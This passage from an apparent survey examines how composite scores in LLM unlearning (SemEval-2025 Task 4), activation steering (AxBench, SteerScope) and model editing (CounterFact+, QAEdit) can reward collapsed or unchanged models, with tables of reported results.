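Two of the organisers' four baselines come close to this calculation. *SHA256 at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (Agrawal and Huang, 2025) reports scores of 0.394 for gradient ascent and 0.395 for KL, which adds a penalty for drifting from the original model on the retain set. The experiments in *LUME* show how this happens. As training went on, scores on the forget and retain sets fell to zero together, while the attack's AUC fell from 1.0 to the ideal 0.5.

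The table ranks these cases and the leading 7B entries by final score. The last column shows the harmonic mean of the same three parts.

| Model or team | Status | Task aggregate | Privacy | MMLU | Final score | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA256 | Disqualified | 0.964 | 0.894 | 0.275 | 0.711 | 0.52 |
| AILS-NTUA | 1st | 0.827 | 0.847 | 0.443 | 0.706 | 0.65 |
| ZJUKLAB | 2nd | 0.944 | 0.048 | 0.471 | 0.487 | 0.12 |
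| YNU | 3rd | 0.834 | 0.139 | 0.436 | 0.470 | 0.28 |
| Wrecked model | Calculated | 0 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.417 | 0 |
| KL | Baseline | 0 | 0.916 | 0.269 | 0.395 | 0 |
| Gradient ascent | Baseline | 0 | 0.912 | 0.269 | 0.394 | 0 |
| Mr. Snuffleupagus | 4th | 0.387 | 0.256 | 0.485 | 0.376 | 0.35 |
| ishumei-Chinchunmei | 5th | 0.496 | 0 | 0.481 | 0.326 | 0 |
| Gradient difference | Baseline | 0 | 0.382 | 0.348 | 0.243 | 0 |
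| NPO | Baseline | 0.021 | 0.080 | 0.463 | 0.188 | 0.05 |
| Unmodified model | Calculated | 0 | 0 | 0.494 | 0.165 | 0 |

Without the gate, two collapsed baselines would have beaten the teams in fourth and fifth place. Salas-Jimenez, López-Ponce and colleagues (2025) report in *GIL-IIMAS UNAM at SemEval-2025 Task 4* that the last of the 14 valid entries scored 0.154, less than the unmodified model. That entry's task aggregate and privacy score were both 0, and it had lost a little MMLU accuracy.

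The three parts are weighted equally but have different ranges. MMLU accuracy varies only between about 0.25 and 0.494, while the other two parts can run from 0 to 1. A model that loses all its measurable general knowledge therefore drops 0.08 in its final score, while going from the worst privacy score to the best adds 0.33.

### The entry that outscored the winner

Agrawal and Huang's team, SHA256, looked for the layers that store facts and restricted the unlearning to the first few layers of the network. Their 7B model had a task aggregate of 0.964, which means that none of the 12 measures can be below about 0.69. The model had therefore lost most of the information it was meant to forget and kept the information in the retain set. But its MMLU accuracy was 0.275, barely better than guessing. Agrawal and Huang suggest that their method overfitted to the organisers' data, which was about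 twice the size of the public data they had used to develop it.

SHA256 gained 0.061 over the winner from the task aggregate and privacy but lost 0.056 from MMLU, for a net lead of 0.005. That lead is small compared with the variation Bronec and Helcl found in their own method, whose final score could differ by as much as 0.089 between random seeds. The two entries' scores can fairly be read as equal, although SHA256 had lost about 90% of its MMLU accuracy above chance and the winner about 20%.

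A harmonic mean would have ranked the winner first without any gate and scored both extreme cases 0. It would still have placed SHA256 second, well ahead of every other team, because chance-level accuracy is 0.25, not 0.

One of Agrawal and Huang's trial runs on the public data kept MMLU accuracy at 0.410, which would have passed the gate, but its final score was only 0.467. Under the scoring formula, they had little reason to prefer that kind of result.

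### The track without a gate

The organisers set no minimum MMLU accuracy for the 1B model, because its accuracy was close to chance before any unlearning. The top five teams all had accuracies between 0.242 and 0.250. MMLU added about 0.08 to each team's final score and did almost nothing to separate them, so the 1B contest had no working test of general ability. SHA256 came second on this model, with a final score of 0.652.

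Agrawal and Huang write that their 1B model kept 88% of its baseline MMLU accuracy. The baseline was 0.27, so a model that guessed at random would have kept 93%.

The clearest failure is the entry that placed sixth out of 24. Salas-Jimenez and colleagues trained the model further on the forget set, measured how the weights changed, and subtracted that change from the original weights. The resulting model had a task aggregate of 0, a privacy score of 0.98 and an MMLU accuracy of 0.269. Its final score was 0.416, almost exactly the score calculated for a wrecked model.

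That MMLU accuracy is probably another sign of collapse, although it looks normal for the 1B model. Badly damaged models of both sizes, from several teams, have accuracies of 0.229, about 0.247 or 0.269. Such a model probably gives the same letter for every question, so its accuracy is the share of questions for which that letter is correct.

On the 7B model, the same method produced nonsense. When asked for an invented person's Social Security number, the model gave a string of unrelated words that ended in "le le le le le". Two versions of this model scored 0.399 and 0.406. The team's valid 7B entry, which used a different method, placed seventh. Salas-Jimenez and colleagues report its score as 0.380, which would have placed fourth. They seem to have listed the attack's AUC in place of the privacy score. Correcting this lowers the entry's score to 0.308, about 0.1 below the two versions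 that produced nonsense.

### Inside the winning entry

In *AILS-NTUA at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, Premptis, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025) split the forget set into small chunks and unlearned them one after another, mixing in a larger amount of retain-set text each time. Their entry won both tracks, and on the 7B model it was the only one in the top five to do well on both privacy and the task aggregate.

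It did worse on the retain set, where its completion scores were 0.995 for the invented biographies but only 0.493 for the stories and 0.556 for the Wikipedia biographies. According to *LUME*, the model had reproduced all of these texts perfectly before unlearning, so it had lost about half the wording of two kinds of documents it should have kept. But all six forget-set measures were above 0.95, and the harmonic mean of all 12 measures was still 0.827.

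The model also produced gibberish on some prompts. When Premptis and colleagues asked for the birth date of an invented person in the forget set, it repeated "25" over and over. This answer scores as perfect forgetting on the exact-match test. The researchers caution that such shortcomings deserve attention "despite favorable metrics".

The winner's lead over second-placed ZJUKLAB came entirely from privacy. ZJUKLAB did better on the task aggregate and on MMLU, but its privacy score was 0.048 against the winner's 0.847, a difference of 0.27 in the final score. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, had measured a privacy score of 0.997 on their own data. With that score in the contest, they would have won with a final score of 0.80.

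The privacy score of 0.048 doesn't show whether the model forgot too much or too little, because AUCs of 0.024 and 0.976 both produce it. Ramakrishna and colleagues interpret it as a sign that some of the information remained in the model, but forgetting too much is at least as likely an explanation. Xu and colleagues built their entry by merging a model that forgot too much with one that forgot too little. The first had a task aggregate of 0.968 and a privacy score of 0.045, much like the official result, and its AUC was 0.022.

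Small changes in training can change this score a lot. Premptis and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.94 after four passes over each chunk and 0.29 after seven, giving privacy scores of 0.12 and 0.58. Somewhere between the two, the AUC passes through 0.5 and the score reaches its maximum of 1. The ideal AUC of 0.5 is also only approximate. Xu and colleagues ran the attack on OLMo as it was before the organisers trained it on the contest's documents, and got an AUC of 0.46. That gives a privacy score of 0.92, about the same as the collapsed gradient-ascent baseline's 0.912.

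### What the gate prevented and what it missed

The gate kept SHA256 from first place and would have excluded three of the four baselines. It probably excluded other entries too, since Srivasthav P and Garlapati (2025) report a score of 0.409 for their 7B entry, higher than the official fourth place, but do not appear in the top five.

It also changed what teams chose to submit. Sun and Li (2025), in *iShumei-Chinchunmei at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, tested many variants of their method on the public data. On the 1B model, two variants that did not train on the retain set scored 0.408 and 0.421 under the official formula, while the best variant that did scored 0.395. (These final scores appear to be printed in the task aggregate column.) Sun and Li discarded the two higher-scoring variants because MMLU accuracy had fallen to 0.229. They took this to violate the organisers' criteria, even though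 the 1B track had no minimum MMLU accuracy.

Ramakrishna and colleagues suspect that teams deliberately stopped unlearning in time to stay above the 0.371 threshold. The 7B entries formed two clusters of MMLU accuracy, one on each side of the threshold, with most entries above it. This is weak evidence, because two clusters would also appear if methods tend to damage models either severely or only a little, and the top five entries had accuracies between 0.436 and 0.485, well above the threshold. Stopping before a model loses general knowledge is also what the threshold was meant to encourage.

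The gate's threshold is easier to criticize. Keeping 75% of the original accuracy is less strict than it sounds, because 0.371 is only halfway between chance and the original 0.494. An entry could lose half of its above-chance accuracy on MMLU, lower its final score by 0.04 as a result, and still qualify.

A threshold also protects only the abilities its test measures. Xu and colleagues asked their merged model 50 common-knowledge questions, and it scored 0.35, down from 0.88 before unlearning. When asked which city the Eiffel Tower is in, it answered with a string of sixes. Its MMLU accuracy was still 0.480, far above the threshold.

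## Scores for steering

Under the SemEval formula, a collapsed model could outscore working entries. The usual composite for steering, from Wu and colleagues' benchmark AxBench, avoids this by scoring each reply separately and giving a reply 0 if it fails completely on any measure.

### How AxBench scores a reply

The steered model answers ordinary instructions, and a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, acts as the judge. It rates each reply 0, 1 or 2 for how clearly the target concept appears (*C*), how closely the reply relates to the instruction (*I*) and how fluent the text is (*F*). The reply's score is the harmonic mean

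3 / (1/*C* + 1/*I* + 1/*F*)

or 0 if any rating is 0. The 27 possible combinations of ratings produce only five different scores.

| Ratings, in any order | AxBench score | Arithmetic mean |
|---|---|---|
| At least one 0 | 0 | 0 to 1.33 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1, 2 | 1.2 | 1.33 |
| 1, 2, 2 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 |

An unsteered model typically gives a relevant, fluent reply that leaves out the concept. It then gets 0 for the concept and 2 each for relevance and fluency, so its AxBench score is 0, although the arithmetic mean would be 1.33 out of 2. A broken model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" might get 2 for the concept and 0 for the other two. Its AxBench score would also be 0, and its arithmetic mean would be 0.67.

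A broken model can't gain points on these ratings by guessing, the way it could on a multiple-choice test. But partial damage still lowers the score only a little, as with any harmonic mean. If steering introduced noticeable errors into every reply but was otherwise perfect, the score would be 1.5 out of 2.

### What unsteered models score

The 12 methods that Wu and colleagues compared do not include an unsteered model. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) tested three unsteered models on 50 of the benchmark's concepts, using a different judge, Qwen-2.5-32B. They scored 0.15 to 0.17, while the same models scored 0.97 to 1.05 when a prompt asked for the concept. The unsteered scores are above 0 probably because some concepts are broad enough to appear in ordinary replies.

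A control score of 0.16 is low, but it matters for methods near the bottom of the ranking. In Wu and colleagues' results, steering with sparse autoencoder features scored 0.151 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.191 on Gemma-2-9B at layer 20. Yang and colleagues, who used the same judge model, found that this method raised scores by only 0.07 and 0.08 over the unsteered models. The two experiments used different samples of concepts, but together they suggest that the models would have reached roughly half of the published scores without steering.

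Xenos and colleagues also tested three other kinds of steering, for which the unsteered scores are much higher. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B. CAA adds the difference between two average activations, SEA keeps the directions associated with the target behaviour, and CCS, their own method, filters out directions that the target shares with other concepts.

| Method | AxBench (0–2) | Personality (0–100) | Emotion (0–100) | TruthfulQA (0–100) |
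|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.17 | 60.7 | 23.2 | 79.5 |
| Prompting | 1.03 | 70.4 | 76.7 | 71.9 |
| CAA | 0.48 | 77.2 | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| SEA | 0.24 | 61.7 | 24.8 | 79.7 |
| CCS | 0.84 | 82.4 | 89.4 | 92.2 |

For personality and emotion, they did not average the scores but reported the strongest effect among settings that kept both fluency and adherence to the prompt above 85%. This threshold excludes models that steering has made incoherent or unresponsive to the prompt, but an unsteered model passes easily, and the judge already found a good deal of each personality trait in its replies. SEA's 61.7 for personality is therefore one point above the unsteered model's score. The TruthfulQA score is the share of truthful answers multiplied by the share of informative ones. Prompting scored lower on that test than no steering at all, which readers can see only because the table includes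 the unsteered model.

The level of a gate can also change a comparison a great deal. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) steered models towards personas such as sycophancy and compared the strength of the trait at fixed levels of coherence. On Qwen2.5-7B, the difference-of-averages method scored 74.8 out of 100 for the trait at a coherence of 80. When they required the coherence that prompting achieved, the method scored only 34.8, compared with 71.6 for prompting.

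### How well the judge agrees with people

Every AxBench score depends on ratings from a language model judge, so Wu and colleagues compared those ratings with people's. According to Yang and colleagues, five participants each rated 30 steered replies from six methods on Gemma-2-9B. The correlation was 0.58 between the judge's ratings and the participants', and 0.57 among the participants.

The judge therefore agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another. But a correlation of 0.57 means that one person's ratings account for only about a third of the variation in another's. The sample was also small and came from a single layer of a single model. Nor does a correlation show whether the judge is consistently too strict or too lenient. That matters on this scale because the difference between a rating of 0 and a rating of 1 can determine whether a reply scores above zero.

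Xenos and colleagues ran a larger check of their own judge, in which 23 people rated 296 replies from four steering methods and an unsteered model. The people and the judge ranked all five in the same order. CCS scored 1.01 with both, while the runner-up's two scores were 0.50 and 0.66. The judge was stricter than people about fluency, so composite scores can match even when the ratings behind them differ. These results support using the judge to rank methods whose scores are far apart, but give less reason to trust small differences.

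A judge whose ratings agree with people's can also miss whatever its instructions leave out. Under the relevance prompt, the judge rates only whether the reply is on the instruction's topic, "regardless of grammar, coherence, or informativeness". A reply to an arithmetic question could get 2 on all three measures if it discussed multiplication fluently and mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge, even if it gave the wrong product. AxBench therefore doesn't measure whether the model can still answer the question correctly.

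### How A-PSR beats prompting

In AxBench's original results, prompting outperformed the activation-steering methods. Heyman and Vandeputte tried to close the gap by imitating a prompt's effect on the model's activations. They ran the model with and without a steering prompt and compared the activations. The prompt changed them strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas simple steering adds the same vector at every token.

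Their method, A-PSR, therefore adjusts the strength at each token:

*h′* = *h* + *α* · *λ*(*h*) · *v*, where *λ*(*h*) = max(0, *w*·*h* + *b*)

Here *w* and *b* are learned, so how much of the steering vector *v* is added depends on the activation. A-PSR does this at every layer and is trained to make the resulting activations as close as possible to those the prompt produces.

A-PSR scored 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, while prompting scored 0.731 and 1.075. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the gains came from stronger expression of the concept, and that relevance dropped noticeably on the smaller model.

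Yang and colleagues' results show the size of this trade-off. The table gives changes from the unsteered model for 50 concepts, on English instructions. DiffMean is the difference-of-averages method, and Random is the same method with shuffled training labels, so its vector is unrelated to the concept. The last column is calculated from the three ratings.

| Model | Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Gain in AxBench score | Gain in arithmetic mean |
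|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| Gemma-2-2B | A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| Gemma-2-2B | DiffMean | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.22 | −0.07 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Random | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Prompting | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.33 |
| Gemma-2-9B | A-PSR | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 0.37 |
| Gemma-2-9B | DiffMean | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.35 | −0.02 |
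| Gemma-2-9B | Random | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

On the smaller model, A-PSR scored 0.36 higher than prompting on the concept rating and 0.43 lower on the other two ratings combined. Its AxBench score was still higher than prompting's, but its arithmetic mean of the three ratings would have been slightly lower.

The difference arises because a reply without the concept scores 0 however relevant it is. If steering changes a reply's ratings from 0, 2 and 2 to 1, 1 and 2, the AxBench score rises from 0 to 1.2, while the arithmetic mean stays at 1.33. The AxBench score suits an application in which the concept must appear. But someone who prefers an ordinary reply to a damaged one might reasonably consider DiffMean worse than no steering, even though its AxBench score is higher.

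A-PSR's lead over prompting also depends on its training data. The table's results come from 144 training examples per concept. In a separate test with 24 examples and a different way of generating text, prompting beat A-PSR on both models, with gains of 0.79 against 0.63 on the smaller model and 1.06 against 0.91 on the larger.

The scores also depend on how the prompt is worded. A language model wrote the prompts in the table, one for each concept. Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed sentence telling the model to include the concept even where it made no sense. On Gemma-2-9B, this sentence raised the concept rating by 1.45, more than A-PSR did, but lowered relevance by 0.51.

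Two methods can have similar scores for opposite reasons. Yang and colleagues repeated the test in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish and calculated how much of each method's gain in AxBench score remained. On Gemma-2-2B, DiffMean kept 46% of its gain and FLAS, a method that moves the activations in several learned steps, kept 43%. DiffMean expressed the concept as well as before, but its losses of relevance and fluency more than doubled. FLAS lost more than half of its concept gain, while its loss of relevance became slightly smaller. In other languages, DiffMean therefore needs better preservation and FLAS needs better efficacy.

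### Damage that AxBench does not measure

Steering can also make a model worse at tasks or less safe in ways that these ratings miss. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that a vector for making Qwen2.5-7B more concise also made attempts to get harmful answers from it succeed more often. Conciseness has little to do with refusing harmful requests, and a short, fluent, relevant reply would still score well on AxBench even if it was harmful.

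Damage can build up over a conversation, too. Xenos and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B through 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were at least partly on-concept and fluent. With CAA, the share fell from 36% to 10% as the model got caught in repetitive loops. It fell from 93% to 80% with CCS, and from 91% to 71% with a prompt placed at the start of the conversation. CCS's lead over prompting grew from 2 points to 9, so a score based on single replies would miss most of the difference.

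Several benchmarks cover some of these effects. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) measures how steering one safety-related behaviour interferes with others, across nine areas of safety. According to Yang and colleagues, FaithSteer-BENCH (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether steering works under normal conditions, preserves the model's abilities and still works when conditions change, but it tests each method at only one strength. Yang and colleagues also cite *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026) as evidence that steering individual features increases control over behaviour but reduces general ability.

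Yang and colleagues' own suite, SteerScope, covers more of these effects at once. It has 15 metrics: the concept rating, eleven side effects, one test of transfer to other languages and two of dependence on training data. The side effects include AxBench's relevance and fluency ratings, along with:

- MMLU, SuperGLUE and MATH, which test knowledge, language understanding and mathematics
- IFEval, which checks whether replies obey exact instructions
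- TruthfulQA, which tests whether the model prefers true answers to common falsehoods
- two measures of social bias
- the rate at which the model complies with harmful requests, and the rate at which it refuses harmless ones

One study tested 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. To combine the side effects, it divided the loss on each of eleven metrics by the range of that metric's scale, then averaged the results. A composite of 0.10 therefore means an average loss of 10% of a metric's range.

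At the steering strength that gave it the best AxBench score, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. Every activation-steering method that had higher efficacy than prompting also had greater composite side effects. Prompting isn't better for every purpose, since A-PSR produces more of the concept, but A-PSR's greater side effects make its lead on AxBench incomplete evidence of an improvement.

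Most of these side effects appear in metrics that AxBench leaves out. The losses of relevance and fluency in the previous table would contribute only about 0.025 to A-PSR's composite on the smaller model and 0.014 on the larger, so the other nine metrics must have worsened by an average of about 10 and 13 percentage points, respectively. On Gemma-2-9B, AxBench would have missed nearly nine tenths of the measured side effects. These figures are approximate because the table covers fewer concepts than the main evaluation.

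### SteerScope's composite

SteerScope's composite is an arithmetic mean that counts an improvement as a negative loss, so a gain on one metric can cancel harm on another. For example, steering might make a model refuse less often, so that compliance with harmful requests rises from 5% to 35% and refusals of harmless requests fall from 30% to 0%. If the other nine metrics don't change, the composite is 0, the same as for an unmodified model.

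This is a plausible case, because both metrics depend on the same tendency to refuse. Yang and colleagues also found that rankings of methods by false refusals correlated weakly or negatively with rankings by most other metrics. Some improvements also appear to come from the concept itself. A few weak interventions raised Gemma-2-2B's MMLU accuracy, and the gains disappeared or became losses when the researchers reversed the steering direction.

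One remedy is to count every improvement as 0 before averaging. The refusal example would then score 0.30/11, or 0.027, which is still very low for a 30-point rise in compliance with harmful requests, because the mean divides the rise by all eleven metrics. Even a rise from 5% to 95% would add only 0.08, less than A-PSR's total. A developer who cares about safety would need a separate limit on compliance with harmful requests.

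The scale's usable range is also narrower than it looks. The calculation below estimates the composite score of a wrecked model, using made-up but plausible starting scores.

| Metrics | Unmodified model | Wrecked model | Loss on each metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance, fluency | 2 out of 2 | 0 | 1.00 |
| MATH, IFEval | 60% | 0% | 0.60 |
| MMLU | 60% | 25% | 0.35 |
| TruthfulQA, SuperGLUE | 60% | 50% | 0.10 |
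| Harmful compliance, false refusals | 10% | 0% | −0.10 |
| Two bias measures | no change assumed | no change assumed | 0 |

The eleven losses add up to 3.55, for a composite of 0.32. A model that produces gibberish can improve on two safety metrics, because its output neither helps with a harmful request nor refuses a harmless one. A-PSR's 0.12 looks much more serious on a scale with an upper end of about 0.32 than it would on a scale from 0 to 1.

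Yang and colleagues tested whether their conclusion depends on equal weights. They drew a million random sets of weights in each of three ways and checked, for each set, whether any other method beat prompting on both efficacy and the reweighted composite. The table shows how often no other method did.

| How the weights were chosen | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Close to equal | 100.00% | 100.00% |
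| Every set of weights equally likely | 99.83% | 99.92% |
| Most weight on a few metrics | 88.61% | 92.07% |

The conclusion is therefore robust for people who care about many side effects. For those who care about only a few, another method beat prompting in about 11% of the draws on the smaller model and 8% on the larger. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that some methods beat prompting on particular abilities.

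Changing the weights doesn't test the effect of letting gains offset losses, since every set of weights drawn allows this. It also can't reveal harm that none of the eleven metrics measures. But Yang and colleagues plot each metric separately for every method and strength, so readers can look for harm that the composite hides.

### Suppressing a concept

All of these scores are designed for steering that adds a concept. When the goal is to suppress a concept, AxBench's formula no longer guarantees a low score for the do-nothing control, because most ordinary replies already lack the concept.

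In Xenos and colleagues' results, the unsteered control has an average AxBench score of 0.16. Any reply with a non-zero score gets between 1 and 2, so between 8% and 16% of replies scored above zero. Suppose that unsteered replies are always relevant and fluent, and that the concept rating is reversed, so that a reply without the concept is rated 2. The unsteered model would then average between 1.84 and 1.95 out of 2, so a steering method that scored 1.9 might have had no effect.

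A wrecked model would still score 0 because its replies would fail on relevance and fluency. So the formula can detect a wrecked model whether the goal is to add or remove a concept, but it detects an ineffective method only when the goal is to add one.

A suppression test needs prompts on which the unmodified model expresses the concept, and the paper should report how often it does. If the concept appears in 80% of replies before steering and 20% afterwards, steering has cut its frequency by three quarters. On ordinary prompts, a fall from 10% to 2.5% would also be a three-quarters cut, but the share of replies without the concept would rise only from 90% to 97.5%.

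Setting the steering strength *α* to 0 doesn't always provide the right control, either. Wu and colleagues also tested clamping, which fixes a sparse autoencoder feature at a chosen level whatever its natural value. Clamping at *α* = 0 switches the feature off, which is itself an attempt to suppress the concept, so the control for a clamping experiment is a run without clamping. Prompts that never activate the feature can't be used to test whether suppression works, because the two runs are identical on them.

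## Whether the underlying tests detect damage

A better formula for the composite helps only if the component tests detect the damage. Suppose a preservation test gives every edited model about the same score, however much damage the edit did. A composite that includes this test will rank methods almost entirely by efficacy and generalization, whether it is an arithmetic mean, a harmonic mean or a product.

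### Unrelated and neighbouring facts

In 2022, Meng and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL with seven editors and ran ZsRE's preservation test, which checks each edited model on unrelated facts. The unedited model answered 24.2% correctly, and the edited models answered between 23.2% and 24.9% correctly. KE scored highest, although it cut the neighborhood score on CounterFact from 78.1 to 30.9. Meng and colleagues concluded that the ZsRE score is "not a sensitive measure of model damage". The test draws its unrelated facts from a wide range of subjects, while an edit is most likely to affect facts about similar subjects.

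CounterFact tests similar subjects, but it can miss spillover too. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) used ROME to edit GPT-2 medium so that it placed the Louvre in Rome. After a mention of the Louvre, the edited model completed "Obama was born in" with "Rome". CounterFact's neighbour prompts do not mention the edited subject, so they do not trigger this failure.

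An extended test, CounterFact+, puts the edited fact before each neighbor prompt. For example, if the edit changes Danielle Darrieux's native language to English, the prompt is a statement that her mother tongue is English, followed by a question about Montesquieu's native language. The model should still prefer "French". The table shows the neighborhood scores after single edits.

| Model | Editor | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
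|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | None | 83 | 63 |
| GPT-J | Constrained fine-tuning | 79 | 54 |
| GPT-J | ROME | 79 | 33 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 82 | 40 |
| GPT-2 XL | None | 78 | 52 |
| GPT-2 XL | Constrained fine-tuning | 71 | 38 |
| GPT-2 XL | ROME | 76 | 14 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77 | 32 |

The unedited GPT-J also loses 20 points, perhaps because language models tend to repeat recent text from the prompt. The damage from an edit is therefore the gap between the edited and unedited models' scores on the same prompts. On GPT-J, that gap grows from 4 points to 30 for ROME and from 1 to 23 for MEMIT, but only from 4 to 9 for constrained fine-tuning.

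A gap of this size can change the ranking under the CounterFact composite. If the CounterFact+ result replaces the neighborhood score and the other two measures stay as Meng and colleagues reported them, ROME's score on GPT-J falls from 91.5 to about 60, and the score for constrained fine-tuning falls from 68.7 to about 61. ROME's 23-point lead disappears, although the formula and the kind of edit are the same.

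The Louvre edit also made related words such as "Vatican" more likely, which the neighborhood score does not register because it compares only the old and new answers. Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues therefore added a measure that covers the whole vocabulary, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' predictions for the next word:

Σ *P*(*w*) · log(*P*(*w*) / *P*\*(*w*))

Here *P* is the unedited model's probability for each word *w*, and *P*\* is the edited model's. The divergence is 0 if the edit changed nothing. On GPT-J, putting the edited fact first made the divergence about 11 times larger for MEMIT, 5 times larger for ROME and 1.6 times larger for constrained fine-tuning. The divergence and the neighborhood score can rank methods differently. On GPT-2 XL with CounterFact+, MEMIT had a slightly lower divergence than constrained fine-tuning but also a lower neighborhood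 score.

### Three faults in tests with reference answers

*Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* criticizes a wider group of tests, those that judge preservation against a reference answer from the dataset. Its first criticism is that the reference is a poor substitute for the model's own answer before the edit. Often the unedited model could not answer the question correctly, and even a correct answer may be worded differently from the reference, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Before any edit, Llama 3 8B's output exactly matched the reference on only 0.5% of the ZsRE questions it could answer correctly.

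The second fault is that many tests give models credit for tokens that are easy to predict from the earlier part of the answer. These tests use teacher forcing, in which the test feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time and checks whether the model would have predicted each next token. Once the test has supplied "Massachusetts", the model is likely to predict "Institute of Technology" whatever the question was. Under teacher forcing, Llama 3 got 40.6% of the answer tokens right on questions it knew and 37.6% on questions it did not, a difference of only three points.

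The third fault is that each prediction counts only as right or wrong, so a change in the model may not affect the score until it is large enough to flip a prediction. CounterFact's comparison of two answers is especially lenient.

To measure how much these faults matter, the researchers made 2,000 simultaneous MEMIT edits to Llama 3 and varied *λ*, the weight MEMIT puts on preserving other knowledge. Lower values should cause more damage. The table compares the usual preservation scores with the share of prompts for which the edited and unedited models have the same most probable next token.

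| *λ* | CounterFact, usual score | CounterFact, same top token | ZsRE, teacher-forced score | ZsRE, same top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 89.3 | 100 | 38.5 | 100 |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7 | 95.4 | 39.4 | 82.6 |
| 15,000 (the usual setting) | 87.7 | 76.8 | 43.4 | 43.6 |
| 150 | 87.1 | 74.1 | 42.9 | 29.4 |

The usual CounterFact score moved by less than 3 points across a ten-thousandfold range of *λ*. On ZsRE, the weakest protection changed the top token on 70% of the questions, yet the teacher-forced score was more than 4 points higher than before editing.

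The proposed replacement compares the edited model with the unedited one, so it needs no reference answers. One version is the KL divergence. The other is the share of the *k* most probable next tokens that the two models have in common. If 7 of the top 10 tokens are the same, the overlap is 70%. The table uses *k* = 1, and larger values give a finer scale.

The choice of test matters most for badly damaged models. In a comparison of ten editors on ZsRE, the model edited with RLEdit scored 36.7 on teacher-forced preservation, close to the unedited model's 38.6, but it kept its original top token on only 1.65% of the prompts. The harmonic mean of efficacy, generalization and the teacher-forced score is higher for RLEdit (54) than for the unedited model (38). Replacing the teacher-forced score with top-token agreement reverses the order, with 5 for RLEdit and 48 for the unedited model.

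These new measures detect any change, including changes that do no damage. If editing teaches a model to reply with a bare name where it used to begin a sentence, the top token changes even though the model knows as much as before. This probably accounts for some of the ZsRE results, since exact matches with the reference rose from 0.2% before editing to about 5% after. The measures also cover only the first token after the question. They followed *λ* closely in the experiment, but partly because *λ* itself limits how far the model moves from its original state. A low overlap is a reason to read the model's answers, but it does not by itself show that they got worse.

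Some recent papers already compare the edited model with the model before editing. *HoReN* (2026) combines the result with efficacy and generalization in a geometric mean. *KLOD* (2026) still uses teacher forcing and reports the arithmetic mean of efficacy, generalization, preservation and general capability. An unedited model would score 1 on preservation because it would be compared with itself. If it scored 0.38 on both efficacy and generalization, as Llama 3 did on ZsRE in the experiments above, and 0.5 on capability, its composite would be about 0.56. *KLOD* describes its average as only a summary and does not use it to choose settings.

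### Feeding the model the correct answer

Teacher forcing also inflates efficacy. Suppose an edit should change someone's employer from the Illinois Institute of Technology to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. A model that ignored the edit would get the first word wrong, but the test would then supply "Massachusetts" and the model would probably get the other three words right. If each word is one token, the do-nothing control would score 75%.

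Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found an average success rate of 38.5% where earlier work had reported 96.8%. They built a dataset, QAEdit, from three standard collections of questions, and used six editing methods to correct Llama-2-7b-chat on questions it had answered wrongly. They then let the model write its own answers and had a second language model judge them.

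The harder questions explain little of the gap, because it also appears on the older datasets. Yang, Sun and colleagues ran both kinds of test on those datasets with three models, and average efficacy fell from 95.6% to 43.8% on ZsRE and from 96.5% to 55.7% on CounterFact.

To find the cause, they changed one part of the test at a time on Llama 3 8B, using 3,000 questions from QAEdit. Each row of the table keeps the changes from the rows above it. GRACE and WISE store edits in added memory modules and leave the original weights unchanged.

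| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual editing test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Task instructions before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
| Model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Judge marks the whole answer right or wrong | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| Model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

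The usual test gives the model both the words and the length of the correct answer. Withholding the words lowered ROME's score by 8 points, and withholding the length lowered it by 23. Without a length limit, models often gave the right answer and then kept generating text. One kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", and another added an irrelevant sentence about a boxer.

Such replies are poor answers for a user, but the edit did store the new fact, so whether they count as failures depends on the purpose of the test. The 38.5% figure measures how often an edited model gives a usable answer, and the share of edits that changed the model's knowledge is probably higher. GRACE's result has a different explanation. It lost more than half of its score when instructions preceded the question, so its edits barely worked outside the exact prompt used to make them.

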